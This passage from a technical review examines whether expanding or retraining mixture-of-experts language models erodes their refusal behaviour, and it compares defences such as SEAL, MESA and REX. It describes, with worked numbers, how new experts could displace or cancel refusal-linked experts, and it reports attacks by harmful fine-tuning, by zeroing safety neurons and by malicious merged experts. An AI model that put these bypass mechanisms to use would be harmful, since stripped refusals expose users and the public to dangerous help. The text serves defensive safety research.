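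The general abilities in the table include knowledge, common sense and following instructions, but not refusal. ESFT selects experts without using harmful requests, so it would retrain a refusal-linked expert that often runs on the new task's data. This could easily happen if each expert serves a mixture of unrelated features. Comparing ESFT's selection for a task with a list of refusal-linked experts would show how much they overlap. Experts outside the selection aren't fully protected either, since the routing to them can still drift.

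RASA, the safety training method from the previous section, also retrains selected experts in place, but chooses them by their response to jailbreaks. *ExpertWeave* (2025) describes a system for serving many ESFT-tuned versions of a model. Each version has its own set of altered experts, so a safety test of the original model or of one customer's version doesn't cover the others.

### When should the router stop learning?

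A new expert is useless until the router learns to send inputs to it, but a router that keeps learning may start sending old inputs to the wrong experts. In *Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) proved that under certain conditions the router has to stop learning.

In one simplified model, a task drawn at random from a fixed pool arrives each round, and the router sends it to a single expert, which adjusts its weights to fit the task's data. Each task is a linear regression, so each expert is just a list of weights. The router updates after each round. Part of its training loss discourages it from sending a task to an expert that would have to change a lot, which leads experts to specialise. Another part balances the load between experts. The router also adds a little random noise to its score for each expert so that it tries different ones.

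The experts settle into their specialities after a number of rounds proportional to how many experts there are. For a while, the experts that suit a task have clearly higher scores than the rest. If the router keeps updating, this lead shrinks until it is smaller than the noise. With σ, a number between 0 and 1, as the measure of how much the tasks vary, the sizes are roughly

$$\underbrace{\sigma^{0.75}}_{\text{early lead}} \;>\; \underbrace{\sigma^{1.25}}_{\text{noise}} \;>\; \underbrace{\sigma^{1.75}}_{\text{later lead}}$$

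If σ is 0.01 and we ignore constant factors, the lead falls from about 0.03 to 0.0003, while the noise is about 0.003. The second stage comes after about ten times as many rounds as the first. From then on, the noise determines which expert a task gets, and the router makes mistakes even though the experts are still good at their tasks. This is probably because settled experts no longer change, so only the load-balancing part of the loss still acts on the router, and it pushes the router toward using the experts equally.

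The remedy is to freeze the router permanently once its scores show that the experts have specialised. In simulations with this rule, forgetting rose while the experts were exploring, then fell almost to zero. Without the rule, forgetting fluctuated widely. A small image classification test gave similar results. Using more experts made the system take longer to settle and did not improve the result.

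This theory only partly matches the practical methods. It assumes a fixed number of experts, whereas adding experts requires training at least one new router vector. Its router takes the data directly as input, so freezing the router fixes which experts it selects, which isn't true in a language model. The theory also assumes that old tasks recur during training, but a developer who teaches a model a new programming language may include no harmful requests in the training data.

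Load balancing is most worth checking in real models, because the theory suggests that over long training it could gradually erase the distinctions that send harmful requests to particular experts.

### Experts trained apart and merged later

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, combines experts that different organisations train separately into one model. It starts from a dense model trained on public text. In every layer, each data owner uses two copies of the model's feed-forward network as two experts. The owner freezes one copy, the public expert, along with the attention layers, then trains the other expert and its router vector on private data.

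To merge the results, the developers collect all the experts in one model and stack their router vectors. No joint training is necessary, but this means each new expert has competed only with the public one. Shi and colleagues therefore subtract a fixed amount from every new expert's score, so a new expert takes the public expert's place only if it scores higher by more than that amount. For example, if the public expert scores 2.0 and a new one scores 2.1, subtracting 0.3 lowers the new expert's score to 1.8, below the public expert's.

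Adding seven experts, for material such as news, code and mathematics, raised the average score over 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4. Removing an expert is as easy as adding one. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same at unrelated tasks. They suggest that a developer could include an expert trained on toxic text when researchers need to classify such text, and leave it out of public products.

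FlexOlmo has no safety expert, and none of its ten benchmark groups measures refusal. The public model had learned only to predict text, so it had no safety training to lose.

Morrison and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FlexOlmo, extended its approach to a finished chat model. Their method, BAR, starts with a dense 7-billion-parameter model and keeps its feed-forward networks as a frozen "anchor" expert. It adds full-size experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, each trained separately alongside the anchor. The safety expert was trained on examples of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones that sound dangerous.

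Freezing all the shared layers, as FlexOlmo does, didn't work for chat models. The tool-use expert needed to learn new special tokens, and with the shared layers frozen it scored 20.3 on tool use instead of 46.4. BAR therefore unfreezes the embeddings and the output layer during fine-tuning, and all the shared layers, including attention, during reinforcement learning. It then averages the shared layers of the different versions, puts all the experts into one model, and trains only the router, on 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples from every domain. The anchor's weights stay fixed throughout, but its input changes because the attention layers that supply it change.

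### What happened to safety in BAR

The benchmarks behind the other six methods don't measure refusal.

| Method | What stays fixed | What the designers tested | Safety benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong-MoE | Old experts and their router vectors | Trivia, translation, dialogue, language understanding | None |
| Dynamic MoE | Not specified | Image classification, a game | None |
| LLaVA-CMoE | All earlier weights and routers | Eight visual question-answering tasks | None |
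| Mixtures of SubExperts | The original model's weights | Two sets of language tasks | None |
| ESFT | Everything except the selected experts | Eight task benchmarks, seven general ones | None |
| FlexOlmo | Public expert and attention | 31 language tasks | None |
| BAR | Anchor expert | 19 benchmarks | Five |

BAR's safety score averages five benchmarks, including HarmBench and a collection of jailbreaks, and a higher score means a safer model. The chat score averages two tests of how well a model answers and follows instructions.

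| Model | Safety | Chat | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 51.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 |
| Mathematics expert added | 69.5 | 43.4 | 57.9 |
| Code expert added | 72.4 | 38.5 | 58.5 |
| Tool-use expert added | 74.9 | 40.6 | 56.5 |
| Safety expert added | 94.0 | 38.7 | 56.2 |

The safety score rose by 23.6 points before the safety expert was added. Much of this gain probably came from general instruction data, which Morrison and colleagues mixed into each expert's training to preserve the model's other abilities. An expert trained on mathematics alone lowered the score from 51.3 to 43.2, whereas one trained on mathematics and general data raised it to 72.7. Code and tool-use experts raised the score even without the general data, to 65.4 and 73.2 respectively, which is harder to explain.

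The table doesn't cover the worrying case, in which a model that refuses well then gains experts for other things, because the safety expert was added last. The upgrade experiments come closer. With the safety expert already in place, Morrison and colleagues replaced the code expert with a better one, and the safety score went from 94.3 to 94.0. When they replaced the mathematics expert, it went from 92.9 to 94.0. So replacing other experts did not meaningfully harm refusal, at least when the router's training data included safety examples. A developer who trained the router only on the new skill might get a different result.

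In the main version, all five experts run for every token, so the router can give the safety expert a smaller weight but cannot drop it. Morrison and colleagues also ran the model with fewer experts per token. With one expert, the mathematics score fell from 56.2 to 12.2, but the safety score fell only to 86.5. Garbled answers are unlikely to explain this high safety score, because a nearly useless model made by averaging the weights of separately trained models scored only 9.1 on the same safety benchmarks. The router seems to select the safety expert fairly reliably, although the averaged attention layers may also contribute to refusals.

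Morrison and colleagues argue that separate training protects safety because later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code can't erase it. The evidence for this is thin, since a dense model retrained on all the same fine-tuning data scored 92.8 on safety and one that continued training scored 93.1, both within about a point of BAR's score.

The fall in the chat score is more worrying. The model lost 10 of its 49 points on chat even though the anchor expert, which was meant to preserve the initial model's abilities, stayed frozen throughout. Chat skills and refusal both come largely from the late stages of training, so a well-aligned model might lose refusals in the same way if later training didn't reinforce them. BAR's results don't show whether the new experts' share of the output or the change in the attention layers caused the drop.

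## Can new experts bypass the aligned ones without changing them?

In principle, new experts can bypass the aligned ones. Under top-k routing, they can displace a refusing expert by outscoring it, while its weights, router vector and score stay the same. Whether this happens in real language models is an open question. Nobody appears to have published the direct test, which would add experts for harmless work to a mixture-of-experts model that refuses well, freeze everything else, and count refusals before and after.

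### Less weight, then no place at all

In the four-expert layer, the router runs A and B on a harmful request, and A, the refusing expert, has a weight of 0.60. Suppose a developer adds expert E for a new task, and E happens to score 2.3 on that request. The layer now runs E and A, and A's weight falls to 7.39 divided by 17.36, or 0.43. Later the developer adds F, which scores 2.1, and the layer runs E and F and no longer runs A.

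| Experts in the layer | Experts that run | A's score | A's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A and B | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| A, B, C, D, E | E and A | 2.0 | 0.43 |
| A, B, C, D, E, F | E and F | 2.0 | 0 |

These scores are invented to illustrate the rule. If A's push towards refusal is proportional to its weight, adding E removes 29 percent of that push and adding F removes the rest. The model might still refuse after E is added, so a developer who tested it at that point could reasonably conclude that adding experts is safe.

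Starting a new expert as a copy of an old one, as Lifelong-MoE does, doesn't avoid the problem. A copy of A with the same router vector also scores 2.0, so A and its copy each get a weight of 0.50 and B drops out immediately. At first the push towards refusal gets stronger, because both experts contribute to it. If training on the new task then changes what the copy does, only A still pushes towards refusal, with a weight of 0.50.

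The effect also depends on how the model calculates routing weights. *SafeStart* (2026), a study of how running fewer experts per token to save time affects safety, records whether each model rescales the weights of the selected experts to add up to 1. In a model that applies softmax over all the experts and doesn't rescale, a new expert lowers the weights of the old ones even if it never runs. A new expert with a score of 1.5 would rank third in the four-expert layer, so A and B would still be selected. But its exponential, 4.48, would raise the softmax sum from 17.62 to 22.10. A's weight would fall from 0.42 to 0.33 and B's from 0.28 to 0.22, shrinking the routed part of the layer's output by a fifth.

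### The condition for keeping a place

An expert runs as long as fewer than *k* others score higher. If A ranks *r*-th among the old experts, it keeps its place when

$$\#\{j \in \text{new} : s_j > s_A\} \le k - r$$

where the left side counts the new experts that score above A. In the four-expert layer, A ranks first and *k* is 2, so A can tolerate one higher-scoring newcomer. B ranks second and can't tolerate any. In a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs eight experts per token, the top-ranked expert can tolerate seven and the eighth-ranked expert none. New experts therefore remove the lowest-ranked of the selected experts first, and how much this hurts refusal depends on where the refusal-linked experts rank on harmful requests.

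A stricter condition guarantees that the layer's selection doesn't change at all. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, use it as a training target for text that their new experts are supposed to leave alone:

$$\max_{j \in \text{new}} s_j \le s_{(k)} - \delta$$

Here *s*<sub>(k)</sub> is the *k*-th highest score among the old experts and δ is a safety margin, which Jin and colleagues set to 0.1. In the four-expert layer the cut-off is B's score of 1.6, so every new expert would have to score 1.5 or less. Training towards the condition doesn't ensure that it holds. In one of the six settings they tried (three models, each with two subjects), the new experts still took 20 percent of the routing weight on general text.

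The margins can also be much smaller than in the four-expert example, where A's score is 0.4 above B's. If a layer runs four experts and the highest of their weights is only 1.1 times the lowest, their scores differ by at most log 1.1, or about 0.1. Four new experts that each scored more than 0.1 above the lowest of those scores would then replace all four.

A bias that affects only the selection, like the one in DeepSeek's V3, can't fully protect A. *PERA* (Hu, Sun et al., 2026) uses such a bias in a controller for humanoid robots that runs two of its eight routed experts. A negative bias on new experts makes it harder for them to displace old ones. In the four-expert layer, a bias of −0.6 lowers E's selection score to 1.7 and F's to 1.5, so the layer runs A and E. But the weights come from the unbiased scores, so E still gets 0.57 and A only 0.43, which doesn't restore A's earlier weight.

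### Bypassing an expert from an earlier layer

Adding an expert to one layer can also displace an old expert in another layer that has no new experts. Suppose the developer adds E to an early layer and leaves the later, four-expert layer unchanged. In a simplified example, the hidden state that reaches the later layer has two entries, 2.0 and 1.6, and the router vectors are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B, (0.3, 0.5) for C and (0.1, 0) for D. Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives the usual scores of 2.0 for A, 1.6 for B, 1.4 for C and 0.2 for D.

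Now E's output changes the hidden state to 1.1 and 1.7. The same router vectors give scores of 1.10, 1.70, 1.18 and 0.11, so the layer runs B and C. C, an old expert, has replaced A, and a developer who looked only at the layers with new experts would not see why. The same mechanism caused the drift that Kim and colleagues measured with every expert and router frozen, except that there attention changed the hidden state.

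### Cancelling a refusal without displacing anything

Methods such as LLaVA-CMoE run the old layer for every token and add the output of small new experts to it, so the new experts cannot displace the old layer. However, the new experts' output can point in the opposite direction from the old layer's output.

According to work by Arditi and colleagues that *SafeStart* summarises, refusal depends on a single direction in a model's hidden states, and a model stops refusing when that direction is removed. Let *v* be this direction, and measure how far each part of the output *h* points along it:

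$$v \cdot h = \underbrace{v \cdot h_{\text{old}}}_{1.0} + \underbrace{v \cdot h_{\text{new}}}_{-0.6} = 0.4$$

If the model refuses only when the total is above 0.5, it now answers the request. The old weights are all unchanged, and the old layer still runs in full and produces the same output as before. The threshold is a simplification. In a real model, the probability of refusing would fall gradually with the total.

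To bypass the aligned experts, new experts would have to push against refusal on harmful requests. This doesn't take a whole layer, since Marbut and colleagues got most of the effect of steering with a refusal direction taken from a single expert. But they subtracted that direction on purpose, and training on harmless tasks does not target it. Such training could still weaken refusal indirectly. Harmless training examples nearly always show the model starting to answer straight away, and an expert that learned this habit could push the model to answer harmful requests too. This is a guess, but the MoE²-LoRA result shows that added modules can badly damage an ability that the old weights still hold. In that work, Qwen3 lost about half its instruction-following score with all its original weights frozen.

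A bypass may also need to last only a few tokens. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites evidence from Qi and colleagues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. If so, new experts that run or push against refusal at the start of the answer could stop the model from refusing, even if the old experts handle the rest.

### Which harmful requests would reach a new expert?

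Training an expert only on harmless data does not train the router to select it for harmful requests, and an expert added for Finnish poetry may never score highly on a request for malware. But without harmful requests in the training data, nothing trains the router to score it low on them either. The score is the dot product of the expert's router vector and the hidden state, and it could be high by chance.

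The risk is greater when the new expert's subject overlaps with a dangerous one. If routing follows topic more than intent, as Zhang and colleagues' comparisons suggest, a new chemistry expert would run on dangerous chemistry questions as well as harmless ones, even though it never learned to refuse. A new security expert could likewise run on requests to break into computer systems.

This could easily go unnoticed in an overall refusal rate. Suppose one in twenty test requests is about chemistry and refusals on those fall from 95 to 45 percent. The overall rate drops by only 2.5 points. A developer would need to test refusals separately on the subjects the new experts were trained for.

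The best evidence that a few new experts can take over a hazardous subject comes from Jin and colleagues, whose method, REX, does this deliberately. It moves hazardous knowledge into new experts so that the developer can delete them before releasing the model. They added eight experts to each layer of Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4, which have 128 or 256 routed experts per layer. The new experts were copies of the existing ones that the model used most for hazardous text relative to general text. Training then steered hazardous text towards the copies and general text away from them.

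| Text | Share of routing weight on the eight new experts, after copying | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 17–27% | 65–76% |
| Cybersecurity | 15–22% | 35–47% |

The eight new experts make up only 3 to 6 percent of each layer, but they had about a fifth of the routing weight on hazardous text before this training. If a developer copies the experts that a new subject uses most, the copies would probably also start with a disproportionate share of the routing weight on that subject.

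The expanded models also kept relying on the new experts after further training. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned these models on 250 million tokens of ordinary data that excluded life science material. Afterwards, removing the new experts still lowered scores on an exam of hazardous knowledge by 11 to 39 points. Before this fine-tuning, removing the same number of randomly chosen old experts from one of the models had made almost no difference.

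These results are an upper estimate of what ordinary expansion would do. REX's training loss directly rewards the router for sending hazardous text to the new experts. REX also scales down the weights of the old experts that were copied, by factors between 0.3 and 0.7. Jin and colleagues warn that these experts would otherwise compete with the new ones for the same text and greatly increase the training needed. That is a reason to think that ordinary training, which leaves the old experts intact, would displace them less. The exam measures knowledge, so the study doesn't show what happened to refusals.

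The robot study is further evidence that new experts affect inputs outside their training data. Hu and colleagues froze the controller, added an expert with about 1 percent as many parameters, and tested the robot on eight fast dances that the expert had not trained on. The robot completed 72 percent of the runs with the expert on and 59 percent with it off. It also completed all 126 motions it already knew, but they tested those only with the expert off, which restores the old controller exactly. Repeating the 126 motions with the expert on would be a more useful safety test. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a new expert can change how the controller selects and mixes the old ones even when their parameters are fixed.

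### Adding experts repeatedly, or from someone else

Old experts become less likely to keep their places with every expansion, because they have to outscore more new experts. The table shows how often an old expert would lose its place if each new expert independently had a 5 percent chance of outscoring it on a harmful request.

| New experts in the layer | Top-ranked old expert, layer runs 2 | Top-ranked old expert, layer runs 8 | Eighth-ranked old expert, layer runs 8 |
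|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1% | 0% | 19% |
| 16 | 19% | 0% | 56% |
| 64 | 84% | 1% | 96% |

The 5 percent figure is made up, and the chances wouldn't be independent, since several experts added for one subject would tend to outscore the old ones on the same requests. But the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figure. Expansions that look harmless one at a time can add up, and a layer that runs only two experts per token, as in Lifelong-MoE, is much more exposed than one that runs eight.

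A developer may also add experts that someone else trained. With FlexOlmo, the merging method from Shi and colleagues, whoever assembles the model can't check the owners' private data for harmful examples. Even without bad intent, an expert trained on private medical records with no examples of refusing would dilute refusals on medical requests, as E does in the four-expert layer. A malicious supplier poses a greater risk. *RogueMerge* (2026) reports that a single malicious contributor can compromise a language model built by merging weights from several sources. Testing the assembled model may not reveal such an expert, because, as *Large Language Lobotomy* (2026) points out, specialisation can concentrate undesirable behaviours in particular experts and make them harder to audit.

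### The nearest thing to a direct test

The closest available evidence comes from BAR, a method that adds full-size experts to a finished chat model. The average safety score rose as the model gained experts, but the results for individual benchmarks and separate experts are less reassuring. Morrison and colleagues trained some experts on data from only one subject, beside a frozen copy of the original feed-forward network, and tested each expert together with that copy. Higher is better in every column of the table. The first two columns measure safety on harmful requests, and the last measures whether the model answers harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

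| Model | HarmBench | WildGuard | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 52.8 | 68.4 | 100.0 |
| Mathematics expert, mathematics data only | 32.2 | 53.3 | 95.6 |
| Mathematics expert, general data mixed in | 66.6 | 77.3 | 98.4 |
| Code expert, code data only | 61.9 | 72.6 | 98.0 |
| Tool-use expert, tool-use data only | 89.1 | 75.0 | 62.8 |

The mathematics expert trained on mathematics alone lowered the model's HarmBench score by 20.6 points, nearly two fifths of its original value, even though the old feed-forward network and the attention layers were both frozen at this stage. BAR initialises each new expert from the model as it was before it learned to chat and follow instructions, so this mixed a network with no refusal training into one that had some.

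This is consistent with dilution or cancellation but doesn't prove either. BAR also trained the embeddings and the output layer at this stage, and those changes alone could have weakened refusals. The model's score on following instructions also fell from 77.8 to 30.1, so the damage went well beyond refusals.

The other single-subject experts didn't lower the HarmBench score. The tool-use expert raised it to 89.1, but the model handled only 62.8 percent of the harmless requests properly, so a general failure to answer probably explains much of this apparent safety. An added expert's effect on refusal seems to depend heavily on its training data. One of the three subjects lowered the score, but three subjects are too few to show how common the problem is.

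Morrison and colleagues added the experts one after another, with general data mixed in. The HarmBench score rose from 52.8 to 62.5 with the mathematics expert, fell to 59.4 with code, and rose to 62.8 with tool use, so performance on plainly harmful requests showed no steady trend after the first expert. The average safety score rose mainly because of two other benchmarks, one of them a collection of jailbreaks.

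These figures don't measure displacement, because BAR normally runs all its experts for every token. Displacement was possible in the runs with fewer active experts, and safety held up fairly well in them. But the router had been trained on safety examples, which a developer expanding a model for some other purpose might not think to include.

### Successive training in models without experts

Several studies have measured refusal over successive training stages in dense models, which have no routing. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on medical questions, then legal reasoning, then code, using 5,000 examples for each. They measured safety after every stage, and in an extension they added finance and science.

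| After training on | Safety score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 |
| Law | 61.5 |
| Code | 43.6 |
| Finance | 32.7 |
| Science | 24.9 |

The model lost more than half its score in three stages, even though none of the subjects was harmful. Other orders of the first three subjects gave final scores between 40.5 and 44.9, so no single subject or position explains the loss. Mistral-7B-Instruct's score fell from 88.7 to 39.2 over the same three stages.

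The score, however, averages the refusal rate on HarmBench with the results of a truthfulness test and a social bias test. A fall of 47.8 points in the average means that the three parts lost 143.4 points in total. Refusal can account for at most 100 of those, so at least 30 percent of the decline came from truthfulness and bias. By the fifth stage, that minimum is about half. The figures show that successive harmless training damages safety in a broad sense, but we can't tell from them exactly how much refusal declined.

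Methods designed to prevent forgetting helped surprisingly little. O-LoRA, which restricts each new task to directions that earlier tasks didn't use, ended at 48.7 after three stages, 5 points above ordinary LoRA. Guo and colleagues explain that O-LoRA protects earlier tasks from each other but has no mechanism for protecting a behaviour such as refusal. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat safety training as the first task in a continual learning sequence and the customer's fine-tuning as the second, and find that refusal fades after harmless fine-tuning much as any other earlier task does.

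An expanding mixture-of-experts model might keep its refusals better than these dense models, because freezing the old experts prevents new training from overwriting them. It might also do worse, because adding experts creates ways to lose refusals that a dense model doesn't have. The dense results don't show which to expect. To find out, researchers would have to record which experts run on harmful requests before and after an expansion, and none of the expansion studies did so.

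## Which defences would still work after experts are added or routing shifts?

Training refusal into a model's shared experts seems the defence most likely to keep working after experts are added. Shared experts run for every token, so new experts can't replace them. However, a new expert's output can still outweigh a shared expert's, and later training can overwrite the refusal training. Nobody appears to have tested this or any other defence on a mixture-of-experts model that then gained experts, so the evidence for each is indirect.

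### Training refusal into the shared experts

Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, attach LoRA modules to a model's shared experts and freeze everything else, including attention, the routers and the routed experts. The modules contain between 0.06 and 0.25 percent as many parameters as the model. The training data is 41,251 prompts, each with one safer and one less safe answer, and the training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a prompt *x* with safe answer *y<sub>s</sub>* and unsafe answer *y<sub>u</sub>*, the loss is

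$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_s \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_s \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_u \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_u \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π<sub>0</sub> is the probability that the original model gives to it, σ is the sigmoid function and β is a constant, here 0.1. The loss falls when the safe answer becomes more likely, or the unsafe one less likely, than in the original model.

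A variant called SEAL++ also protects the neurons in the shared experts that already respond differently to harmful and harmless requests. It penalizes changes to the weights attached to them, which are usually 1 to 3 percent of the total.

Meng and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning all their weights on 300 harmful examples, three times over. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with.

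| Model | Before the attack, original | Before the attack, SEAL | After the attack, original | After the attack, SEAL | After the attack, SEAL++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5 | 15.6 | 86.9 | 74.3 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 61.3 | 8.5 | 94.1 | 86.5 | 87.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7 | 2.4 | 77.8 | 48.9 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8 | 1.1 | 53.2 | 47.1 | 33.8 |

SEAL helped in every model, and average scores on five general benchmarks fell by less than one point. But after the attack, the protected models still complied with 47 to 87 percent of harmful requests. In DeepSeekMoE, SEAL had cut compliance by 53 points, but the difference was only 8 points after the attack. SEAL++ was better than SEAL in two models and worse in the other two, so its extra penalty has no clear benefit here.

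The attack changed the shared experts' weights. The router can't skip a shared expert, but further training can still teach it to comply. SEAL should therefore last longer under methods that freeze the shared experts during later learning, as ESFT does, than under methods that train everything. The attack used only harmful examples, so harmless training might do less damage.

### Can a signal that always runs be outweighed?

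Suppose that the four-expert layer also has a shared expert, whose output *S(u)* pushes the hidden state towards refusal. As before, let *v* be the refusal direction and suppose that the model refuses when the total push is above 0.5. If the selected experts' weights add up to 1, the layer's push is

$$v \cdot S(u) + \sum_{i \in T(u)} p_i\,\big(v \cdot E_i(u)\big) \;\ge\; v \cdot S(u) + \min_{i \in T(u)} v \cdot E_i(u)$$

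because a weighted average can't be lower than its lowest member. Say the shared expert contributes 0.7, A contributes 1.0 before weighting, and the other old experts contribute nothing. The total is 0.7 + 0.60 × 1.0, or 1.3. If the new experts E and F replace A and B and are neutral about refusal, the total is 0.7 and the model still refuses. If E and F each push against refusal by 0.3, the total is 0.4 and the model answers.

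Adding experts to the layer dilutes a routed expert like A but doesn't weaken the shared expert's own contribution. The shared expert's effect then depends on how strongly the selected experts' outputs oppose it. But the bound covers only one layer with a fixed input. New experts in many layers could each subtract a little, and new experts in earlier layers could change the input so that the shared expert contributes less.

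The best evidence on this comes from a second attack, in which Meng and colleagues zeroed the neurons in the routed experts that respond most differently to harmful and harmless requests and left the shared experts unchanged. This resembles an expansion in which the routed experts stop contributing to refusal, except that nothing takes their place. The table orders the models by the total width of their shared experts, in neurons per layer.

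| Model | Width of shared experts | Harmful requests, original | Harmful requests, SEAL | Jailbreaks, original | Jailbreaks, SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5,632 | 39.4 | 14.8 | 67.1 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 2,816 | 74.2 | 13.8 | 88.1 | 54.9 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 1,536 | 48.0 | 25.5 | 58.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 512 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 38.2 | 49.1 |

SEAL kept most of its benefit on plain harmful requests in models with wide shared experts. In Qwen3.5, whose shared expert is about a tenth as wide as Qwen1.5-MoE's, the attacked model was less safe with SEAL than without it. Meng and colleagues suggest that the small shared expert can't make up for the lost routed neurons, and that training it may have altered routing that used to support refusal. That would work against SEAL's aim of making safety independent of routing. GLM-4.7-Flash also did slightly worse on jailbreaks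 with SEAL. Four models are too few to show that width is the reason, but developers should be wary of relying on SEAL in a model with a small shared expert.

Training the shared expert also worked better than training routed ones. In Qwen1.5-MoE, Meng and colleagues gave three routed experts the same safety training, in a comparison modelled on the expert repair in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*. After they zeroed neurons in both kinds of expert, the undefended model complied with 26.3 percent of harmful requests. The rate was 25.9 percent with only the routed experts trained, 16.6 percent with only the shared expert trained, and 4.8 percent with both trained. Their abstract presents the last figure as a combination with a router-level defence, but the routers stayed frozen in that test. They leave combinations with a routing penalty to future work.

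SEAL can't be used on models without shared experts, such as gpt-oss, Qwen3 and Mixtral. The nearest equivalent for those models is BAR's arrangement, which runs every expert for every token, although the safety expert's weight can shrink as the model gains experts.

### Spreading refusal over more experts

If refusal depends on a dozen experts, losing them seriously weakens it. *MESA* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce this risk by training refusal into 10 to 15 percent of a model's experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 10 percent is about 614 experts, compared with the 12 that SAFEx identified.

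MESA chooses these experts with optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving a quantity from one distribution to another with the smallest total penalty. It sets the penalties from how often each expert runs on 500 safety examples and 500 general ones. Sun and colleagues argue against choosing the busiest experts, which can contribute little more, and against choosing idle ones, which the router would rarely select. They prove that the smallest router change that could noticeably raise an expert's use grows as one over the square root of its current routing weight, so an expert with a hundredth of another's weight would need a change at least ten times as large. MESA mostly picks experts between these extremes.

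It then trains the selected experts on safe answers and trains the router towards a target. For each input, the target routing weights π* minimise

$$\text{cost}(\pi) + \varepsilon\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

where *p*<sub>ref</sub> is the original routing and ε sets how strongly the target stays near it. For safety inputs, the cost moves weight towards the chosen experts. For general inputs, Sun and colleagues set the cost to zero, so the target is simply the original routing.

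The table shows the effect of each part. The WildJailbreak column gives the percentage of safe answers to a set of disguised harmful requests. GSM8K is the set of school mathematics problems.

| Weights trained | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WildJailbreak | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, GSM8K | Qwen3, WildJailbreak | Qwen3, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 56.0 | 75.3 | 96.7 |
| Router only | 60.2 | 52.9 | 84.4 | 82.0 |
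| All experts | 83.0 | 8.3 | 88.5 | 31.2 |
| Selected experts only | 76.2 | 51.5 | 92.1 | 36.7 |
| Selected experts and router, no routing targets | 83.1 | 61.0 | 92.4 | 49.2 |
| MESA | 90.9 | 66.1 | 97.7 | 96.4 |

The Qwen3 results matter for any model that keeps learning. Training only the selected experts, with the router's weights fixed, lowered the model's mathematics score by 60 points. Adding the routing targets recovered almost all of that loss. The likely explanation is that the retrained experts changed the hidden states, which disturbed later routing, so the router had to change to keep making its old choices.

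Sun and colleagues also disabled the five or ten experts most active on safety data. In most settings, MESA stayed safer than both the original model and a defence built on SAFEx. They ran another attack that searches for routing choices that lead to harmful answers. It succeeded 15.4 percent of the time against the SAFEx-based defence on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but never against MESA or ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, so the result isn't evidence for spreading refusal in particular.

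In the test most relevant to expansion, Sun and colleagues halved the output of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's routed experts, as if new experts had taken half of their weight. The MESA version still answered safely 93.1 percent of the time on WildJailbreak, compared with 40.2 percent for the original model. So MESA's safety doesn't need the routed experts at full strength. In a real expansion, though, new experts would supply the other half of the output and could make the model less likely to refuse.

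Spreading refusal over several experts makes the loss from displacement more predictable, but no smaller on average. Suppose a layer runs eight old experts with equal weights, and new experts take three of the eight places at random. The layer has a 3 in 8 chance of losing all its refusal if one old expert holds it, but always loses three eighths if refusal is spread evenly over the eight. Spreading is usually safer, because the remaining five eighths may be enough for the model to refuse. But it doesn't help on a subject where new experts take all eight places.

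MESA also conflicts with methods that retrain existing experts. After MESA training, the experts that run most on programming tasks overlapped more with those that run on jailbreaks written as code, reaching 23 percent overlap in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Sun and colleagues see this as a strength because these experts now handle both programming and refusal. But if a developer later uses ESFT to improve the model's programming, ESFT would select and retrain the experts that programming uses most, and could overwrite the refusals that MESA trained into them.

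### Leaving less harmful knowledge to reach

A model that stops refusing can only give dangerous help that it knows how to give. REX aims to reduce that knowledge by moving it into removable experts. During the move, Jin and colleagues let hazardous text change only the new experts and the routers. General text changes only the old experts and the routers, and the new experts are unavailable while the model processes it. Because the old experts are not trained on hazardous text during the move, their knowledge of it should fade.

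Deleting the new experts leaves a good deal of hazardous knowledge behind, so Jin and colleagues add a cleanup step. It trains some of the remaining experts to bring the hidden states for hazardous text close to a fixed random vector while keeping those for general text near their old values. The table gives Qwen3.5's scores on MMLU and on the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice exam on hazardous knowledge. Guessing would score 25 on either exam.

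| Version of Qwen3.5 | Biology hazard test | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| New experts deleted, no cleanup | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| Cleanup only, applied to the original | 41.6 | 81.8 |
| New experts deleted, then cleanup | 32.4 | 77.2 |
| Cleanup only, then fine-tuning | 78.8 | 82.0 |
| Deletion and cleanup, then fine-tuning | 63.0 | 79.4 |
| Cleanup, fine-tuning with the new experts in place, then deletion | 42.8 | 78.7 |

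REX brought the hazard score most of the way down to chance but also lowered the MMLU score by about 5 points. Across the three models that Jin and colleagues tested, most of the MMLU loss was in ten biology and health subjects that make up only 15 percent of the questions, so removing knowledge of dangerous biology evidently also removes some knowledge of ordinary biology.

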